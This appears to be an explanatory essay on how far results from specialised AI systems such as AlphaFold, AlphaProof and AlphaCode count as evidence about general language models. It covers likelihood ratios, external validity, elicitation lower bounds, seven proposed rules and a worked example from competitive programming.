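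In one well-known puzzle, the solver must say where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. The puzzle's demands might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rating instructions to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and estimated each model's level on every scale from how its success changed as questions demanded more of that ability.

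Comparing a model's ability levels with a question's demands predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its level on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4. A common factor might predict the same failure but could not show which ability was too low.

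A program trained on the question ratings predicted success on individual questions better than programs that worked directly from the questions' text, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. The ability levels also showed differences between models that would not be visible in a single score. Larger models had more knowledge, while models that reasoned step by step gained most in areas such as logic, mathematics and understanding other minds. The scale for how unusual a question is helps show when a model may be relying on memory.

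ADeLe can describe one model without comparing it with others, but only if the model can attempt the questions. All 15 models in the study were language models from three families. A chess engine could not answer most of the questions, so ADeLe could not supply the engine's missing scores either.

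## What the cases have in common, and rules for carrying evidence across

The table compares the main cases. The last column gives the time between the specialised or hybrid result and a comparable result from general models.

| Task | Specialised or hybrid result | What people took it to show | What general models did later | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy (2020) | AI will speed up biology | Four chat models without tools scored slightly above a random walk (November 2026) | No match after six years |
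| Chess | AlphaZero beat the leading engine (2017) | Simple methods may master many tasks | The best played like strong club players (November 2026) | No match after nearly nine years |
| Matrix multiplication | AlphaTensor found faster methods (2022) | AI can discover algorithms | Gemini models improved on the best known methods for 14 sizes of matrix, as part of AlphaEvolve (2025) | Under three years, but only in a hybrid |
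| Olympiad geometry | AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems (January 2024) | A language model can supply the insight in a proof | Gold-medal level on a whole olympiad paper (July 2025) | 18 months, on different problems |
| Olympiad proofs | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored one point below gold (July 2024) | Reliable reasoning needs a symbolic part | Gold-medal level without Lean (July 2025) | One year |

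How long general models take to catch up with a specialised system depends partly on how good that system was. AlphaZero played chess better than any person, whereas 58 students did better than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 at the 2024 olympiad. General models therefore had less to catch up on in mathematics, and they have since surpassed the 2024 result. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced full marks at the 2026 olympiad, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved.

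### Why proofs came quickly and protein structures did not

Much of mathematics is already text. Textbooks and worked solutions give the steps between a problem and its proof, so a model can learn those steps by predicting the next word. Protein structures are also public as text files, but these give only the result, the coordinates of the atoms. Nobody writes out the steps that lead from a sequence to its coordinates, so a language model has no worked examples to imitate.

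Checking is also easier in mathematics. Lean can check any number of attempted proofs of a new theorem, but checking a predicted structure for a new protein requires a laboratory measurement, so extra attempts help less with structures. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) generated 16 structures for each protein domain in the CASP16 set. A single attempt had a mean TM-score of 0.635. Choosing the attempt that most resembled the others raised the mean to 0.642, while using the measured structure to choose the best one would have raised it to 0.679. Without a verifier, selection therefore achieved only about a sixth of the possible gain.

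The form of the answer also matters, because a model can repair a proof line by line, but every coordinate in a protein structure has to fit all the others. In the Fold2Reason project, Liu and colleagues gave the original Qwen3.5-9B each protein's sequence, along with any available alignment and templates, and asked it to write coordinates with step-by-step thinking turned off. Its mean TM-score was 0.02 under the stricter of two scoring rules. A complete random chain scores about 0.14, so many of Qwen's coordinates were probably missing or mislabelled. Qwen's internal states were also no more useful to a folding network than the letters of the sequence, so the form of the answer does not fully explain the poor result.

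Developers have probably also worked much harder on mathematics than on protein folding. They have less reason to teach a chat model to predict protein structures when it can run AlphaFold instead. This is conjecture, because companies do not disclose how much protein data they use.

Chess is a useful check on these four explanations. Game records are text, a short program can check every game, and a move takes only a few characters, yet general models are still far behind specialised engines. The gap could be due to a lack of effort or to how strong the engines are. Five cases are too few to separate the explanations, especially since developers tend to work on problems that are easy to check.

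### How far one result should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how strongly a result supports a claim. In its likelihood-ratio form,

odds after = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

The odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is large when the result would be much more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

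AlphaFold 2's success in 2020 bears on two claims. The first, the solvability claim, is that protein structure can be learned from known sequences and structures. The second is that a particular chat model can predict protein structures without tools. The invented numbers below illustrate the difference.

Suppose that before AlphaFold's result, a biologist gave the solvability claim a 50% chance of being true. If structure was learnable, she gave AlphaFold a 20% chance of success, because any one team might still have failed. If it was not learnable, such a result would have required a leak or a scoring error, which she gave a 0.1% chance. The result was therefore 200 times as likely if structure was learnable, which raises her probability for the claim from 50% to 99.5%.

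She also gave the chat model a 1% chance of being able to fold proteins. It could do so only if structure was learnable, so if it can, AlphaFold's chance of success is again 20%. If it cannot, structure might still be learnable, and AlphaFold's chance of success is about 10%, which makes the likelihood ratio only 2.

| Claim | Before | Chance of the result if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | After |
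|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure is learnable from known sequences | 50% | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 99.5% |
| This chat model can fold proteins | 1% | 20% | About 10% | 2 | 2% |

The second probability could not rise much above 2%, however convincing AlphaFold's result was. The biologist already believed that if structure was learnable, this chat model had a 2% chance of having learned it. AlphaFold removed her doubt about whether structure was learnable but did not change that 2%. The calculation assumes that the two systems have no other connection. If AlphaFold's accuracy came mainly from something the chat model shares, such as attention layers, the ratio would be higher.

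Testing the chat model has a much larger effect. Suppose it scores close to a random walk, as would 98% of models that cannot fold proteins but only 5% of models that can. The biologist's 2% estimate then falls to about 0.1%. If the prompt is so poor that half of the capable models would also fail, her estimate falls only to about 1%. A failure is therefore weaker evidence of inability when the elicitation is poor.

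### When a result carries over

A study has external validity if its conclusions hold outside the study's conditions. Burden distinguishes two questions about external validity in AI. One is whether a test designed for one kind of subject is valid for another. The other is whether a test predicts how a system will perform in real use. The first question arises when evidence from AlphaFold is used to draw conclusions about a chat model, and the second when performance on olympiad problems is used to predict performance in research.

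In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) observe that researchers usually list the threats to applying a result from one population to another, but rarely state the assumptions that would justify doing so. They call an effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population from the original experiment and ordinary observations of that population, without repeating the experiment.

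Their example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treatment cures 60% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. If three quarters of people in Los Angeles are younger, it cures 50% overall. If only half are younger in New York, the estimate there is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

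This is correct only if people of the same age respond the same way in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. The Los Angeles result needs no adjustment if New Yorkers differ in skill only because they learn the language younger, but it does need adjustment if they differ because they are older. The recorded data could look the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the two cities differ.

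A test score can mislead in the same way language skill can, because a person and a chess engine may have the same rating for different reasons.

Pearl and Bareinboim also draw diagrams of the causes of an outcome and mark each cause that may differ between the two populations. If every cause may differ, we can't use the experiment to predict the outcome in the new population. In a comparison of AlphaFold with a chat model, we would mark most of the important causes, including the training data and the form of the output.

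This comparison is only an analogy, because the theory concerns the effects of treatments. The theory applies more directly to the effect of a harness, such as a loop in which a model revises its proofs in response to Lean's error messages. This loop helped Gemini but not the specialised Goedel-Prover-V2. Before expecting it to help a third model, a researcher would need to know how well that model can use error messages.

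### Lower bounds and failures

A success shows that the tested system can do at least that well under the same conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls this a lower bound on the system's capabilities. It argues that tests cannot establish an upper bound, because testers cannot know whether they have brought out everything a model can do.

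In a computer security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one kind of memory flaw. Other researchers then put the same model in a new harness, where it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. The 100% is a lower bound only for GPT-4 Turbo with that harness and several attempts, not for the model in an ordinary chat or for any other model.

One exception is that an agent able to correctly run another system, such as ESMFold, can do at least as well as that system.

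Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that a system lacks a capability. This is true of a single test with a poor prompt. But if a model keeps failing with varied prompts, suitable tools and plenty of computing time, it is much less likely to have the capability, though no test can rule it out.

### The rules

The cases suggest seven rules for anyone who wants to use a result from one system as evidence about another:

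1. Name the whole system tested, including its harness, tools and number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, so a score for "Astra" is ambiguous. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on people who use AI, similarly advises treating a single study as evidence about "a specific configuration".
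2. Say which claim the result supports. AlphaGeometry is better evidence that machines can solve olympiad geometry than that they need a neural network to do it. Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability is already assuming some theory of what capability means, and should state it.
3. List the causes of the success and check which ones the target system shares. AlphaZero relied on unlimited exact feedback, and Lean provides something similar for proofs, so AlphaZero was reasonable evidence that AlphaProof could work. It was much weaker evidence about protein folding.
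4. Run the weakest baseline that might work. Copying the most similar known structure scores 0.844 on the CAMEO-2025 proteins but only 0.469 on CASP16. Calpha's 0.900 on the first set is therefore a smaller improvement over copying than its 0.635 on the second.
5. Count the attempts and the verifier's errors. Few of FunSearch's runs found the record cap set, and when correct answers are that rare or rarer, even a fairly accurate verifier may accept more wrong answers than right ones.
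6. Test the target system directly, with controls. Liu and colleagues tested BioMatrix, a language model trained on protein sequences, structures and text, on 200 proteins. They found 15 of the sequences word for word in its training data. Its larger version scored 0.96 on those and 0.28 on the rest.
7. Date every failure and state the elicitation. When Mungall and Joachimiak gave Claude Opus 4.6 their 20 kinases with a replaced aspartate, it labelled 18 of them active at low effort but only 2 at high effort. Newer Claude models did better still.

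### Trying the rules on competitive programming

Competitive programming is a modest test of the rules. Contestants write programs to solve set problems, and the organisers run each program on hidden test cases.

DeepMind announced AlphaCode, a system specialised for programming contests, in February 2022. DeepMind trained it on 715 GB of public code and then on contest problems (*Programming Is Hard*, 2022). AlphaCode ranked in the top 54% of more than 5,000 participants on the contest website Codeforces, and DeepMind estimated its rating at 1238. It generated up to a million programs per problem and submitted about ten. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes this large-scale sampling, followed by filtering and clustering, as essential to its performance.

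By the first two rules, AlphaCode showed that a system that samples and filters programs could perform about as well as a median contestant. It was much weaker evidence of how well a chat model would do with a single answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released more than two years later, still had a lower rating than AlphaCode.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lets readers separate some of the causes of later progress. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are general models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1 further on programming and adding a selection strategy designed by people.

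| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, without a selection strategy | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The full selection strategy added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, but 285 of those came from just rejecting programs that failed the public tests. Without this weaker baseline, the more elaborate parts of the strategy would have seemed much more important than they were.

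OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students. The system generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants. The gold threshold was about 360 points out of 600.

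| System on the IOI 2024 problems | Submissions per problem | Points |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, full selection strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3, simple selection | 50 | 396 |

o1-ioi had written enough good programs for a gold medal, but its strategy could not pick them out within 50 submissions. With 10,000 submissions, the contest's own grader did the selecting, so the 362 points are not comparable with a human score.

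For o3, OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. The model often checked a fast solution by writing a slow, simple one and comparing their outputs. OpenAI concludes that o3's training made the hand-designed strategy unnecessary. This is plausible, but o3 was also a later model with more training. Running both models with both selection methods would show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the selection method. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, although it reports that the problems postdate the model's training data and that a search found no sign of them there.

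o3's score does not set a lower bound for other reasoning models. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) tested three of them on the same IOI problems. None scored more than 138, and a bronze medal took 217. The same study found that some models could reach medal-level scores at other contests despite relatively low success rates on the first attempt.

The number of attempts still mattered in 2025. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight general-purpose model, to reach gold-medal level on that year's IOI problems. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups.

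*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports how much training and procedure each added to one small model's score on those problems. The model scored 130 points at first and 291 after specialised training. A procedure that repeatedly tests and improves its programs raised the score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438. The procedure might have added fewer points without the training, so the 177-point gain cannot be credited to the procedure alone. A larger specialised system then scored 535 at the 2026 IOI, ahead of the best human contestant's 498.

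General models had also overtaken the best human programmers by then. In July 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest for top programmers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that let it use more computation. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that there were two problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It also reports that a year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter this division, so an undated claim about that weakness would soon have become false.

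In 2022, all four explanations for the quick progress on olympiad proofs also applied to programming. Programs are text, tests can check them easily, the answers are fairly short, and companies had good commercial reasons to improve their models' coding. General models reached AlphaCode's estimated rating with o1-preview in September 2024, about two and a half years after AlphaCode, although the ratings come from different contests. This fits the pattern but supports it only weakly, because the outcome is already known.

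### Whether the rules are too strict for forecasting

A forecaster could object that the rules require a direct test, which is impossible for a model that does not exist yet. In 2024, nobody could have tested the general models that reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad a year later. So every forecast about future models has to rely on evidence from other systems.

But forecasters can use indirect evidence under these rules if they give it the right weight. In the invented example, AlphaFold's success doubled the chat model's chances. Several weak results can also combine into stronger evidence. If three independent results have likelihood ratios of 2, 3 and 4, their combined ratio is 24, which raises a probability of 1% to about 20%. Forecasters go wrong if they treat related results as independent, for example by counting three successes separately when all three depended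 on the same verifier.

Specialised successes are also better evidence about future general models than about current ones. AlphaFold showed developers that a model could predict protein structures, and what kind of data and design could work. They can use that knowledge to train a later model, as the Calpha project has begun to do.

The times in the first table are a poor basis for a forecast on their own, because they come from a few famous cases that all began with DeepMind systems. Averaging only the cases where general models caught up would leave out protein folding and chess, which have already taken the longest.

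Barnett and Thiergart argue that a single improvement in training could produce a dangerous ability and its milder "precursor" at the same time. This is a problem for safety forecasts because developers often hope the precursor will appear first and give them time to respond. Abilities can also change quickly. In competitive programming, OpenAI's system went from being too weak to enter AtCoder's algorithm division to winning it in about a year.

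The certainty people need also depends on what they plan to do. A 2% chance that a model could help design a dangerous protein may justify restricting access until someone has tested the model. A drug company that wants to rely on the same model needs much stronger evidence. The same estimate can inform both decisions, as long as nobody presents the 2% as proof that the model can do this.

A forecast that follows the rules can still be bold, but it has to be specific. For example, someone could predict a 40% chance that, by the end of 2028, a general model without tools will average a TM-score above 0.5 on proteins released after its training. This forecast specifies the system, task, conditions and date, so later tests can show whether a model reached that score.
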